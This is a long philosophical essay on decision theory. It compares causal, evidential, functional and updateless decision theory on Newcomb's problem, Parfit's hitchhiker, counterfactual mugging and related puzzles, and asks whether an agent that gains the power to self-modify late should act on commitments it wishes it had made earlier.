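# Acting on Commitments an Agent Wishes It Had Made Before It Could Self-Modify

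## The problem of commitments that were never made

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know what will follow from its choices. In most situations the rival theories agree. They disagree when somebody else can predict what the agent will do and acts on the prediction, because the agent may then benefit from being the kind of agent that will later do something that leaves it worse off, such as paying a debt nobody can collect. An agent that foresees such a situation can commit itself in advance. A person might sign a contract, and a computer program might rewrite its own code. Nearly everyone who writes on the subject thinks the agent should do so if it can. They disagree about whether an agent that could not commit itself until after the prediction was made should act as though it had done so in time.

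### Acts, policies and two rules for choosing

An agent starts with a prior, the probabilities it assigns to the ways the world might be before it takes its observations into account. When it observes something, it updates: it drops the possibilities that the observation excludes and rescales the probabilities of the rest. The resulting probabilities are its posterior. A policy is a function that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. For example, a policy might include the rule "pay if I reach the town", where the act is handing over the money.

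An agent can rank acts by its posterior or rank whole policies by its prior. In ordinary problems, where no one is predicting anyone else's choices, the two rankings lead to the same behaviour, so people rarely distinguish them.

The two leading theories both rank acts by the posterior. Under causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) alike, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by a probability, adds up the products and takes the act with the highest total. They differ over which probability goes into the sum. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* gives the two formulas, with a for an act, o for an outcome and U for utility:

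EDT: value of a = Σ U(o) × P(o | a)

CDT: value of a = Σ U(o) × P(a □→ o)

The first probability is the one the agent would assign to o on learning that it had done a. The second is the probability that o would come about if the agent did a, holding fixed everything the act cannot cause. Two familiar sentences illustrate the difference. "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did" is plainly true, given that Kennedy was shot, but "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, somebody else would have" is a much stronger claim about how events would have gone. An EDT agent therefore picks the act that would be the best news, while a CDT agent picks the act with the best effects.

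These two rules recommend different choices in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which an agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already prepared the opaque box and left. She put the $1,000,000 in it if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only that box.

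The EDT agent reasons that it can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 if it takes one box and 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000 if it takes both, so it takes one. The CDT agent reasons that the million is already either there or absent. Whatever probability it gives to the box being full, taking both adds $1,000, so it takes both and usually leaves with $1,000. It can foresee this. Before the predictor has studied it, the CDT agent will therefore sign a contract that forces it to take one box, if offered one, because signing at that point causes the predictor to fill the box.

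Gary Drescher's variant is a problem for EDT as well. Both boxes are now transparent, and the predictor puts in the million if and only if she predicts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the $1,000. If the agent does see both full, the CDT agent still takes both. So does the EDT agent, because it can already see the million and leaving the $1,000 would give it no further evidence that the million is there. With a 99% accurate predictor, agents like these will almost always find the large box empty. As *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out, either agent would accept a binding precommitment to leave the $1,000 whenever the large box is full, because it would then win a million in 99 cases out of 100 and $1,000 in the remaining one, which raises its expected winnings to $990,010.

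### Parfit's hitchhiker

*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) describes a case with the same structure but no boxes. Parfit imagines that his car breaks down at midnight in a desert. The only other driver will take him home for a large reward, which he cannot pay until they arrive. He cannot lie convincingly, and he never does what he believes will be worse for himself. Paying once he is home would be worse for him, so he knows he would not pay. The driver can tell, and leaves him there for the night.

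Parfit argued that the stranded man cannot simply decide to keep the promise, even though deciding would get him home. A person who knows that he never does what is worse for him also knows that he will not pay, and nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do. A disposition to keep promises even when doing so is worse for him would help. Parfit held that a self-interested person who could acquire this disposition would be irrational not to.

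In later versions, the traveller is dying of thirst and values his life at $1,000,000. The fare is $1,000, payable from a cash machine in town. Nothing will enforce the payment, but the driver can detect lies with 99% accuracy by reading faces. If she errs equally often about payers and non-payers, a traveller who would pay can expect 0.99 × ($1,000,000 − $1,000) = $989,010, and one who would not pay can expect 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. Adding the $1,000 that the traveller starts with to each figure gives exactly the expected winnings in the transparent-box problem. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the two problems as equivalent, and they find it suspicious that many people would pay the driver but take both boxes.

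*Parfit's Hitchhiker*, an article on the case, points out that the driver only needs to be fairly good at reading faces, provided the resulting change in the traveller's chance of survival is worth more than $1,000 to the traveller. On the figures above, accuracy slightly over 50% is enough.

Once a CDT agent reaches the town, it keeps the money, because the ride is over and paying has no further good effect. An EDT agent also keeps the money. It already knows that it is safe, so learning that it had refused to pay would be evidence only that the driver had misread its face. Yet in the desert, before the driver had looked at it, either agent would gladly have bound itself to pay.

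### Counterfactual mugging

The traveller who pays in the hitchhiker case has already had the ride, but in Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), the agent has received nothing when it must decide whether to pay. A perfectly honest and reliable predictor called Omega tells the agent that it has tossed a fair coin and asks for $100 because the coin came up tails. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would hand over the $100 on tails.

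Before the toss the paying policy looks excellent:

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

The refusing policy earns nothing whichever way the coin lands. If Omega sometimes errs, but equally often about payers and refusers, the paying policy is still better as long as Omega is right more than 50.5% of the time.

After the toss, the agent knows that the coin fell tails, so it is choosing between losing $100 and losing nothing. Nesov ruled out the easy reasons to pay. The agent will never meet Omega again, so it cannot be paying to build a reputation. The coin is deterministic, so the agent cannot reason that some version of itself gets the prize in another branch of a quantum universe.

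The article on counterfactual mugging on LessWrong, the discussion forum where much of this literature first appeared, distinguishes the problem from the earlier cases by who benefits. In Newcomb's problem and the hitchhiker, the agent that bears the cost is better off for being disposed to bear it. In counterfactual mugging, the benefit goes to a version of the agent in a history that did not happen. Someone could therefore consistently pay the driver and refuse Omega, and this difference matters to several of the arguments about commitment.

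### Committing beforehand and refusing afterwards

An agent precommits by actually doing something in advance that fixes how it will later act. In Nesov's example, an agent that knew of the game beforehand could contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if it ever refused Omega the $100. Refusing would then cost more than paying. An agent can also precommit without a third party through self-modification, which means changing its own decision procedure.

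LessWrong's *Pre-Commitment* distinguishes formal precommitment, such as leaving a deposit or rewriting one's source code, from "effective" precommitment, in which every agent in a deterministic universe is already committed to whatever it will do. If effective precommitment counted, the question of what to do without a commitment could not arise, so the dispute only makes sense for formal precommitment. The predictor must be able to detect such a commitment, and it must actually hold the agent to the act.

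CDT and EDT agents would both take such a step if they had the chance early enough, but the deadline differs between them. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* shows this for counterfactual mugging by supposing that Omega predicts the agent from a copy, such as a detailed scan. A CDT agent will commit to paying at any time before the scan, because the commitment will then affect what the copy does. Between the scan and the announcement of the toss, it will decline even though it does not yet know how the coin fell, because it can no longer affect the copy. An EDT agent will commit at any time before it learns the result, because it treats its own choice as evidence of what the copy does. The same reasoning applies to the other two problems.

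| Problem | Cost of the act | A CDT agent would commit | An EDT agent would commit | Either agent, if uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent Newcomb | $1,000 | until the predictor studies it | until it sees the boxes | takes both boxes |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | $1,000 | until the driver reads its face | until it learns that it has the ride | keeps the fare |
| Counterfactual mugging | $100 | until Omega scans it | until it learns how the coin fell | keeps the $100 |

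The table's EDT column holds only if the agent regards its choice as correlated with the prediction, which is usually a premise of the stories. Both columns also leave out the possibility that the agent is the copy inside Omega's simulation. An agent that took this possibility seriously might pay on ordinary CDT or EDT grounds, because its payment could be what earns the $10,000.

Under those assumptions, both theories are dynamically inconsistent. Given an early chance to commit, an agent following either one would strictly prefer a different choice from the one it will make in the moment. The agent facing Omega wants money on both occasions and reasons correctly both times, and only its information changes. By contrast, when someone sets an alarm at night and silences it in the morning, their desires have changed.

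### When the chance comes too late

An agent can miss its chance to commit because it does not know about the game or because it is not yet able to bind itself. Nesov's agent did not know that the game existed until the coin had landed. According to *Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, an EDT agent needs both a full understanding of the situation and an opportunity to precommit before it learns what is in the boxes. An agent that commits by self-modifying has no such opportunity until it gains that ability, and the coin may already have landed by then.

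Suppose the agent gains the power to rewrite itself only after the coin has come up tails, or only once it is in the town, and it wishes it had committed earlier. Does this wish give it a reason to pay?

Once the coin has landed tails, an earlier commitment would, by the agent's present probabilities, only make it give up $100 for nothing. The agent would have an ordinary regret only if the coin had landed heads. A commenter on Nesov's post imagined that case, in which Omega explains that it would have paid the agent $10,000 had it not predicted a refusal. On tails, "I wish I had committed" can only mean that committing would have been the better choice by the probabilities the agent held at some earlier time. The question is whether that earlier valuation, which the agent has since abandoned for good reasons, has any bearing on what it should do now.

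The hitchhiker case raises a further puzzle about how an uncommitted agent reached the town at all. If the agent is going to refuse to pay, the driver must have misread it, which happens one time in a hundred. If the driver is infallible, no agent that would refuse reaches the town, so an agent in town that plans to refuse is planning something that cannot happen. Counterfactual mugging doesn't depend on such an error, because Omega asks for $100 whenever the coin lands tails, whether or not the agent would pay.

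Which version of the problem an agent faces depends on the order of four dates:

- the start, when the agent begins to exist with its original prior;
- the prediction or toss, when the predictor forms its view of the agent or the coin falls (these can be separate events, as they are when Omega scans the agent well before tossing);
- the first chance to self-modify;
- the act, when the agent must pay or refuse.

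If an agent that understands the game can first self-modify before the prediction and the toss, it can use that chance to commit to paying. The hard cases are those where the chance comes afterwards. Suppose Omega scans an agent on Monday and tosses the coin, which lands tails. On Tuesday the agent gains the ability to modify itself, and on Wednesday Omega explains everything and asks for the $100.

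One answer is that only actual commitments count. The agent made none before Monday, so on Wednesday it keeps its money, however good a commitment would have been. Yudkowsky and Soares report that some causal decision theorists, among them Burgess and Joyce, accept the resulting inconsistency over time as rational. In a related defence, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne argued that if a decision rule leads agents to disaster only when they cannot bind themselves, the disaster does not count against the rule. Meacham rejects this claim in *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010).

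Another answer is to commit from now on. On Tuesday the agent rewrites itself to follow the policy that looks best at that point, and it will pay in muggings where the scan and toss are still to come. The policy doesn't cover Monday's game, so the agent still refuses to pay on Wednesday. CDT leads a self-modifying agent to roughly this position. Yudkowsky and Soares, drawing in part on *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015), say the agent should give up CDT for future problems and keep using it for those already under way. Decision theorists call this procedure Son-of-CDT. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* proposes a broader commitment, inviting readers to commit at once to doing whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to. The hitchhiker in that essay made the commitment before going into the desert, so an actual commitment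 was in force when the driver looked at him. The wording alone does not settle whether a commitment made on Tuesday should also cover a coin that fell on Monday.

The third answer is that the agent should act as if it had committed from the start, and pay on Wednesday. This is the idea behind updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai first set out in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Demski and Garrabrant, in *Embedded Agency* (2019), describe the theory as having the agent do "whatever your earlier self would have committed to do". Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar claim for functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. They argue that such an agent does not need binding precommitments, because it already acts as it would ideally have precommitted to act. For the agent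 in the example, the start is a real date in its past, a year before the coin fell, but an agent first switched on after Monday would have no such date.

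## The view that only commitments actually made bind the agent

An agent that refuses to pay Omega on Wednesday because it never committed to paying can still agree that paying was the better policy before Monday. Defenders of the refusal have to explain why a decision theory isn't flawed when agents who follow it can foresee a loss and still incur it.

### Satan's apple

One explanation comes from a puzzle without a predictor. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, imagine that Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve decides whether to take each piece in turn, speeding up so that she finishes within an hour. She can take any finite number of pieces without penalty, but if she takes infinitely many, she must leave the Garden, and staying there matters more to her than any amount of apple.

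Eve is better off taking the first piece, whatever she does about the others. If she takes finitely many others, she can add the first and still stay in the Garden. If she takes infinitely many others, she has to leave anyway and is better off with the extra piece. The same reasoning applies to every later piece, so she takes them all and has to leave the Garden.

If Eve could irrevocably bind herself at the start, she could commit to taking only the first million pieces. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that if she can't, and is sure that none of her choices will influence later ones, rationality requires her to take every piece. Resolving to stop after a million doesn't help, because she will still do better to take the next piece when it arrives. To make this easier to accept, they replace Eve with an infinite row of advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece and caring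 only about Eve. Adviser 37 cannot affect what the others do, so he should recommend taking piece 37. The others reason the same way and Eve loses the Garden, but it is hard to identify an adviser who made a mistake.

Arntzenius and colleagues reply to the objection that the whole sequence is irrational even though each choice in it is rational. They argue that an agent faces only one decision at a time, so a norm that applied only to sequences would give her no motive to decide differently. They write that agents like Eve suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind".

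They still think that rational people should welcome the ability, and they fault anyone who has it but doesn't use it. Their example is Fred, who wins a prize if he says "1" on infinitely many of an infinite series of occasions. He says "0" every time, because no single answer makes a difference. If forming an intention at the start would have made him more likely to win, he was irrational not to form it, but if he had no such ability, he made no irrational decision. By the same standard, an agent that understood Omega's game and could have rewritten itself on Sunday would be at fault for not doing so, while an agent that first gained the ability on Tuesday would not be.

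### The Binding Principle

Meacham turned this defence into a general principle, and the defence's three originators confirmed that it was their position. Under the Binding Principle, if a theory "has a counterintuitive result that only arises for agents who cannot bind themselves", the result doesn't count against the theory. In Meacham's sense, an agent who can bind herself has extra acts available, each leading directly to the outcome some strategy would have produced. An agent who can't bind herself lacks these options, however strong her willpower. The principle also needs an exemption for rules that themselves refer to binding. Without one, it would excuse a plainly bad rule on which agents maximise expected utility when they can bind themselves and minimise it when they can't.

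The principle protects EDT better than CDT. EDT agents do badly with transparent boxes only if they cannot bind themselves before they look, so the principle excuses EDT. Meacham then considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor makes her prediction before the agent's birth. A CDT agent that could bind itself from its first moment would still see no point in committing to one box, because nothing it does can influence the prediction. It takes both boxes and usually gets $1,000. The principle does not excuse CDT here, because the bad result arises even for agents who can bind themselves.

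A CDT agent created after Omega's scan is in the same position, and anyone who thinks it should refuse to pay needs another defence of the refusal. One defence, from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, is that irrational people will naturally end up rich if a good predictor rewards predicted irrationality. Meacham grants that this is consistent but doubts that it would persuade anyone who does not already accept CDT.

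Meacham rejects the Binding Principle because he thinks that appealing to binding replaces the agent's problem with a different one. He compares it to a defense of CDT in a case called Death in Damascus. A man must go to Damascus or Aleppo, and Death, a superb predictor, is waiting in the city he predicted the man would choose. As soon as a CDT agent settles on one city, it concludes that the other would be better. A defender of CDT might answer that the man would have a 50% chance of survival if he could choose by tossing a coin whose result Death can't foresee. But a man with such a coin faces a different problem. Omniscience would also help the man, and nobody excuses a theory's bad results on the ground that omniscient agents would avoid them.

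He accepts a weaker claim, that a theory is not to blame for a bad result if no theory could avoid it unless agents bind themselves. That claim doesn't excuse CDT or EDT, because some rules avoid these results without binding. He constructs one such rule himself, which tells agents to do what they would have wanted to bind themselves to do.

Meacham's objection seems right but not decisive. If predictable losses count against a theory, they do so whether or not the agent could have bound itself. But a defender of CDT or EDT could accept that the losses count against the theory and argue that the alternatives have worse problems, or could deny that the agent who refuses on Wednesday has lost anything it had reason to protect.

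### Earlier selves as other people

Anthony DiGiovanni takes the second course. He builds on what the philosopher Brian Hedden calls time-slice rationality, which treats a person at noon and the same person at one o'clock as separate decision-makers. DiGiovanni calls them "0-you" and "1-you". They share most of their values but have different evidence, and no single body of evidence has authority over both. What 0-you wanted matters to 1-you only as the wishes of another person with whom 1-you may need to coordinate.

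On this view, 0-you should bind 1-you whenever it can and would benefit from doing so. It can also plan around 1-you, for instance by turning down an attractive first offer because it foresees what 1-you would do with the second. But if 0-you didn't bind 1-you, 1-you should take whichever act is best on its own evidence. Together they may then produce a result that both consider worse than another they could have reached. DiGiovanni does not count this as a failure of rationality in either, since neither controlled the whole sequence.

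DiGiovanni thinks that if 0-you merely intended to leave the $1,000 in the transparent-box problem, that intention binds 1-you no more than one person's endorsement of a social norm binds everyone else.

In reply to the objection that people constantly carry out earlier intentions, DiGiovanni argues that in most such cases either nothing relevant has changed or the intention has already settled the behaviour and left nothing to decide. Someone who has worked up the will to go to the gym finds it easier, once there, to go in than to go home. Someone who promised to keep a secret has a conscience that makes telling it unpleasant. He struggles to imagine getting himself to feel worse about taking two boxes he can see are full than about taking only one. He suspects that people overestimate how far their intentions bind them, in which case they may be giving up money for a commitment they never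 really had.

Joe Carlsmith describes the opposite intuition. In the desert, he would gladly rig up a bomb that would blow off his arm in the city if he failed to pay the driver, so he asks why he shouldn't skip the bomb and just pay. DiGiovanni responds by imagining that the traveller's mother, who values his survival as much as he does, finds him in the city with the driver. The driver, who is too frail to do any harm, demands that the mother burn $5. She has no reason to, however glad she is that her son is alive, and DiGiovanni thinks the traveller in the city is in the same position. But the driver in this story didn't rescue the son because of a prediction about his mother, which weakens the comparison. If the driver had, someone who thinks the traveller should pay would probably also think the mother should burn the $5.

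DiGiovanni also considers the suggestion that 1-you is really choosing a policy, and that leaving the $1,000 is the policy that makes the most money. He replies that this is true only under a prior that leaves the contents of the boxes open. Since 1-you knows the contents, he says, the suggestion assumes what it needs to prove. Meacham makes the same complaint against the opposing side. People who ask why an agent should do what seems reasonable by its initial probabilities instead of its current ones beg the question if they already take "reasonable" to mean maximising expected utility by current probabilities. Both complaints are fair. DiGiovanni's starting point, that an agent wins or loses from its own present perspective, is coherent and attractive, but it is also an assumption.

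Holding this view doesn't require accepting causal decision theory (CDT). A reader of DiGiovanni's post sketched a time-slice version of functional decision theory (FDT) that would take one box when the big box is opaque and both boxes when they are transparent. It would also refuse to pay Omega, because an agent that has seen tails no longer cares about the branch in which the coin fell heads.

### Dispositions worth having and acts worth doing

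Agents who pay tend to end up richer, but philosophers disagree about whether this makes paying rational. David Gauthier held that it is rational to act on the dispositions that it is rational to have. Parfit thought instead that it could be rational to make oneself act irrationally, which he called "rational irrationality".

Richard Chappell's *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* adapts one of Parfit's stories. Tom always carries out his threats, whatever it costs him, and everybody can tell. He straps on a bomb and threatens to blow up himself and his neighbour Joe unless Joe shines his shoes. Joe shines them, then takes a pill that makes him ignore threats at any cost. Everybody can tell this too, so Tom leaves him alone. Later, Tom has a mental glitch and threatens Joe again. Joe ignores the threat, and both of them die. Chappell thinks Joe was right to take the pill, but that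 ignoring this last threat was disastrously foolish.

Chappell applies the distinction to Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky had written that Rachel, who takes both boxes and gets $1,000, envies Irene, who takes one box and gets $1 million, only for her choice. Chappell replies that Rachel would like to have Irene's disposition when the predictor makes its prediction and then take both boxes, so she doesn't want Irene's choice.

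A commenter on *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* objected that Rachel's ideal is unattainable, because acts only ever come from dispositions, and Omega would have read any instruction to take both boxes in an agent's source code. The objection succeeds against a perfect predictor. It does not help Joe, who has exactly the disposition he wanted but faces a live bomb because Tom made a mistake.

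Alexander Pruss (2025), in *An instability in Newcomb one-boxing*, makes a similar point about predictors who can err. Someone who knows she has a one-boxer's character can infer that both boxes contain money, so she has an obvious reason to take both. She can also predict that she will take only one. Pruss sees nothing unusual in this, because people with weakness of will often foresee that they will fail to do the rational thing.

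Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, holds that an agent that binds itself turns its future self into an automaton, which takes one box without deciding to. A rational agent can therefore end up taking one box even though, in Schwarz's view, no agent can rationally decide to. Omega's agent on Wednesday has no binding plan to execute, so it has to decide, and given its own information and goals it should keep the $100.

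Schwarz doubts that even the disposition to take one box is clearly worth having. In a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon works out what the agent would do in Newcomb's original problem and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if the agent would have taken both boxes. Everybody takes both boxes in this case, so agents who would have taken one box in the original get $1,000, and agents who would have taken both get $1,001,000. Without knowing which demon is more common, nobody can say which disposition earns more. A reader answered that many people in ordinary life reward those they judge trustworthy, and that vengeful demons are rare. Schwarz replied that real people also care about integrity, reputation and one another, so once everything they value is counted, everyday cooperation may not resemble Newcomb's problem very closely.

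The gap between disposition and act is widest in the blackmail case that Schwarz uses against Yudkowsky and Soares in *On Functional Decision Theory*. A person has a ruinous secret, and a blackmailer demands a single payment of $1 to keep quiet. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and the victim is certain that nothing like this will ever happen again. Functional decision theory recommends refusing, because blackmailers tend to leave refusers alone. Schwarz objects, "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table". He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts.

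Schwarz also disputes the claim that FDT agents do better. Among agents already facing the blackmailer, those who follow CDT lose $1 and those who follow FDT lose everything. FDT looks better only if the comparison also covers which situations agents get into. Schwarz thinks this second comparison is legitimate, but he treats it as a question for an engineer building an agent to do well over its lifetime. Even the engineer could instead build a CDT agent with a vengeful streak, who would rather be ruined along with a blackmailer than give in.

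FDT agents also consider more than the effects of their own dispositions. Schwarz imagines someone deciding whether to have children, knowing that it would make him miserable and believing that his father followed FDT in the same situation. If FDT recommended against children, he might never have existed, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore recommends having them, which leaves him much worse off than CDT would, and the case involves no predictor.

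### The Bomb case

William MacAskill's Bomb case raises the stakes to the agent's life. As *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* retells it, an agent must take one of two transparent boxes, Left or Right. Taking Right is safe but costs a little money. Left contains a live bomb, which Omega put there because he predicted that the agent would take Right on seeing a bomb in Left. If he had predicted Left, he would have put no bomb there. His error rate is one in a trillion trillion. The agent is the last person in the universe and has a happy life. It will never meet another agent or face another prediction, so it has no reputation to protect.

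CDT and EDT agents take Right. FDT recommends Left, and the reason is easy to see if Right costs, say, $100 and V is the value of the agent's life in dollars:

Policy of taking Left on seeing a bomb: expected cost = 10⁻²⁴ × V

Policy of taking Right on seeing a bomb: expected cost ≈ $100

The first cost is smaller unless V is more than $10²⁶. But an agent that acts on this result when the bomb is in front of it will die to save $100.

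People who think that only actual commitments count can accept that, before Omega made his prediction, a CDT or EDT agent would have welcomed a device that forced it to take Left, because the device would almost certainly have saved the fee at a negligible risk of death. The case therefore doesn't show that making such a commitment would be bad. But if nobody installed the device, the agent is choosing between paying $100 and dying. Schwarz's complaint about blackmail applies here too, since nearly all the supposed benefit of being disposed to take Left despite the bomb comes in histories where Left contains no bomb.

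Defenders of FDT reply that an agent disposed to take Left will almost never find a bomb there. If eight billion people with that disposition each faced the problem once a year for the age of the universe, the chance that any of them would see a bomb would be about one in ten thousand. Almost everyone who sees a bomb is disposed to take Right and therefore pays the fee.

This is a good reason to want the disposition, but it doesn't explain why an agent should act on it once it faces the bomb. The figure of 10⁻²⁴ was the chance that an agent with this disposition would face a bomb, and the agent now knows that it does. It needs a reason to keep judging its act by the old probability, and the rarity of the situation isn't one. *Coherent Care*, an essay on LessWrong, offers a possible reason by claiming that a decision problem is more than the point at which the agent decides. Part of the essay's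 case comes from the standpoint of someone designing an agent. A designer would choose Left, but the agent looking at the bomb is not in the designer's position.

The case for taking Left also depends heavily on the stipulated error rate. If the agent values its life at $10 million, taking Left stops being the better policy once the chance of error exceeds one in 100,000. Hardly anyone could be that sure of a predictor, so even an agent that ranked policies by its prior would probably take Right in any realistic version. Bomb is therefore a poor guide to what such agents would do in practice, although the disagreement about principle remains.

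### Why an earlier self would overrule a better-informed one

The agent in front of the bomb knows everything its earlier self knew, and also where the bomb is. Ordinarily, an earlier self wouldn't want to overrule a later self that knows more. For example, someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella is happy to wait for the forecast.

On DiGiovanni's account, the earlier self can have reason to bind the later one without expecting it to make a mistake. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the earlier self (0-you) wants the later self (1-you) to take only the big box, because the predictor fills that box for agents who will do so. The benefit comes from the prediction, before 1-you acts. In counterfactual mugging, the later self is the better judge of what to do given tails, but the earlier self was considering both outcomes of the toss. The earlier self therefore has good reason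 to bind the later self if it can, but a later self that isn't bound has good reason to keep the $100.

DiGiovanni also allows that 0-you might benefit from convincing itself that updateless reasoning is correct, if the conviction would last until 1-you chooses. This reason for adopting a belief depends on the belief's effects, and it applies only if an earlier self stood to gain from them. People have used updateless reasoning even where there was no such self, for example to decide what someone should infer from their own existence. DiGiovanni objects that there was never a time when he was waiting to find out whether he would exist.

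## What a self-modifying agent commits to and what it leaves out

An agent that can bind its later self has to choose what to bind it to. When the agent that Omega scanned on Monday gains the ability to rewrite itself on Tuesday, it could install a single promise, a rule for one kind of game, or a complete policy covering everything it might observe. If rewriting takes no resources, it should install the complete policy. In any situation it left out, it would fall back on an updateful procedure, which judges acts by what the agent believes at the time. The agent can foresee on Tuesday that this procedure will sometimes choose acts it would already want to prevent.

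An agent chooses its policy using the decision rule it has at the time, so CDT and EDT agents install different policies. This difference determines whether the agent pays Omega on Wednesday.

### How the agent chooses a policy

Suppose that the agent has existed since 5am and first becomes able to rewrite itself at 7am. Installing a policy is an act, so the agent evaluates it as it would any other act, using the probabilities it holds at 7am. With π for a policy and P₇ for those probabilities, the formulas for the two theories become:

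EDT: value of π = Σ U(o) × P₇(o | install π)

CDT: value of π = Σ U(o) × P₇(install π □→ o)

The agent installs the policy with the highest value. From then on, it performs whatever act the policy assigns to its observations, without reconsidering whether the act is worthwhile. Such an agent is forward-only updateless, meaning that it ranks policies using everything it had learned by 7am and doesn't change the ranking in light of what it learns later.

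It helps to put Omega's game into the formulas. Let h be the agent's probability at 7am that the coin will land heads or already has. Let q be the probability that Omega predicts payment if the agent installs a policy of paying, and r the probability that Omega predicts payment if the agent installs a policy of refusing. The paying policy is worth h × q × $10,000 − (1 − h) × $100, and the refusing policy is worth h × r × $10,000. Subtracting one from the other gives:

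advantage of paying = h × (q − r) × $10,000 − (1 − h) × $100

With a fair coin and a perfect predictor that has not yet scanned the agent, h is 0.5, q is 1 and r is 0, so the advantage is the usual $4,950.

If the agent already knows that the coin fell tails, h is zero and the $10,000 prize drops out of this sum. The agent's knowledge therefore limits what it will commit to, because a policy gets no credit for a prize in a history that the agent has ruled out.

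The prize also disappears if q equals r, because the choice of policy then makes no difference to the prediction. A CDT agent works out q and r by considering what Omega would predict if the agent installed each policy, holding fixed everything the installation can't influence. Under this causal limit, if Omega scanned the agent at 6am, q and r are equal, whatever their value, and paying only adds a chance of losing $100.

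The causal limit doesn't apply to an EDT agent, because its q and r are conditional probabilities. A good enough scan at 6am would have let Omega foresee what the agent would install at 7am, so installing the paying policy is strong evidence that Omega predicted payment. The evidence would vanish if the agent had already worked out from its own code what it was about to install, but the standard treatment assumes that it hasn't. An EDT agent thus leaves out of its commitment only what it already knows, while a CDT agent also leaves out what it can no longer cause.

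Both limits are matters of degree. If the scan is still to come, paying remains the better policy until the agent is about 99% sure that the coin fell tails. An agent that was 95% sure would still expect to gain 0.05 × $10,000 − 0.95 × $100 = $405. Now suppose Omega scanned a CDT agent at 6am but might scan it again after 7am and use the new scan instead. If the agent will never find out which scan Omega used, and still thinks heads and tails are equally likely, it will install the paying policy as long as it puts the chance of a second scan above 1%.

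The agent doesn't need to have heard of Omega by 7am. According to Arbital, a CDT agent rewriting itself doesn't have to list the problems it will meet, because it can install a general rule for dealing with anyone who predicts it from information about its new code. Such a rule would cover Nesov's agent, which learned of the game only when Omega asked for the money, if the agent rewrote itself before the scan and before learning the result of the toss.

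### Four timings of Omega's game

In each case below, the agent becomes able to rewrite itself at 7am, the coin lands tails, and Omega asks for $100 at 10am. The dollar figures are the agent's expected gain, calculated at 7am, from installing the policy of paying.

| Case | Coin toss | Omega's scan | Successor of a CDT agent | Successor of an EDT agent | Fully updateless agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
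| (a) | 9am | 8am | pays (+$4,950) | pays (+$4,950) | pays |
| (b) | 6am, result unknown to the agent at 7am | 8am | pays (+$4,950) | pays (+$4,950) | pays |
| (c) | 9am | 6am | refuses (−$50) | pays (+$4,950) | pays |
| (d) | 6am, agent knows by 7am that it fell tails | 6am or 8am | refuses (−$100) | refuses (−$100) | pays |

In case (b), the coin fell before the CDT agent could do anything, but the agent only needs to affect the prediction, which is still to come. The agent can be as uncertain about a past toss as about a future one, so a coin that has already fallen can be just as good a bet as one that hasn't.

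Only the causal limit applies in case (c), so it stops the CDT agent from committing but not the EDT agent. In case (d), the knowledge limit stops both agents, whenever the scan takes place. If the coin had fallen heads, Omega would have predicted that the agent would refuse after learning the coin fell tails, and would have kept the $10,000. But by 7am neither agent gives that possibility any weight.

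A fully updateless agent pays in all four cases, and gaining the ability to self-modify doesn't change its behaviour. It judges policies by its 5am prior, which gave the coin an even chance of landing heads in every case. It also treats Omega's scan, early or late, as a prediction of the procedure it is now running, so it counts the prediction as depending on its choice. It therefore calculates an expected value of $4,950 for paying in each case. It pays even in case (d), where it has known since before 7am that paying would cost it $100 and bring it nothing.

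Both parts of this reasoning are necessary. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that chooses whole policies without updating on its observations but counts only the causal effects of its choice. They find that it still disregards predictions based on code it can no longer change, so it would refuse in case (c).

The agent that Omega scanned on Monday combines features of cases (b) and (c), since the toss and the scan were both over before it could rewrite itself. It refuses to pay if it followed CDT on Tuesday, but pays if it followed EDT, because on Tuesday it had not yet heard how the coin landed. If Omega had announced the result on Monday evening, an EDT agent would have refused as well.

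### The hitchhiker who gains the power on the way

The same reasoning applies to the traveller in the desert, with q and r now standing for the chances of getting a ride:

advantage of paying = (q − r) × $1,000,000 − q × $1,000

| When the traveller becomes able to rewrite itself | Successor of a CDT agent | Successor of an EDT agent | Fully updateless agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the driver reads its face | pays | pays | pays |
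| After the reading, before she announces her decision | refuses | pays | pays |
| In the car | refuses | refuses | pays |
| In town | refuses | refuses | pays |

If the driver is 99% accurate and hasn't yet read the traveller, installing the paying policy gains either traveller $979,010. The two travellers differ only between the reading and the announcement. That interval may last only a few seconds, so the hitchhiker case rarely shows the difference between the two theories.

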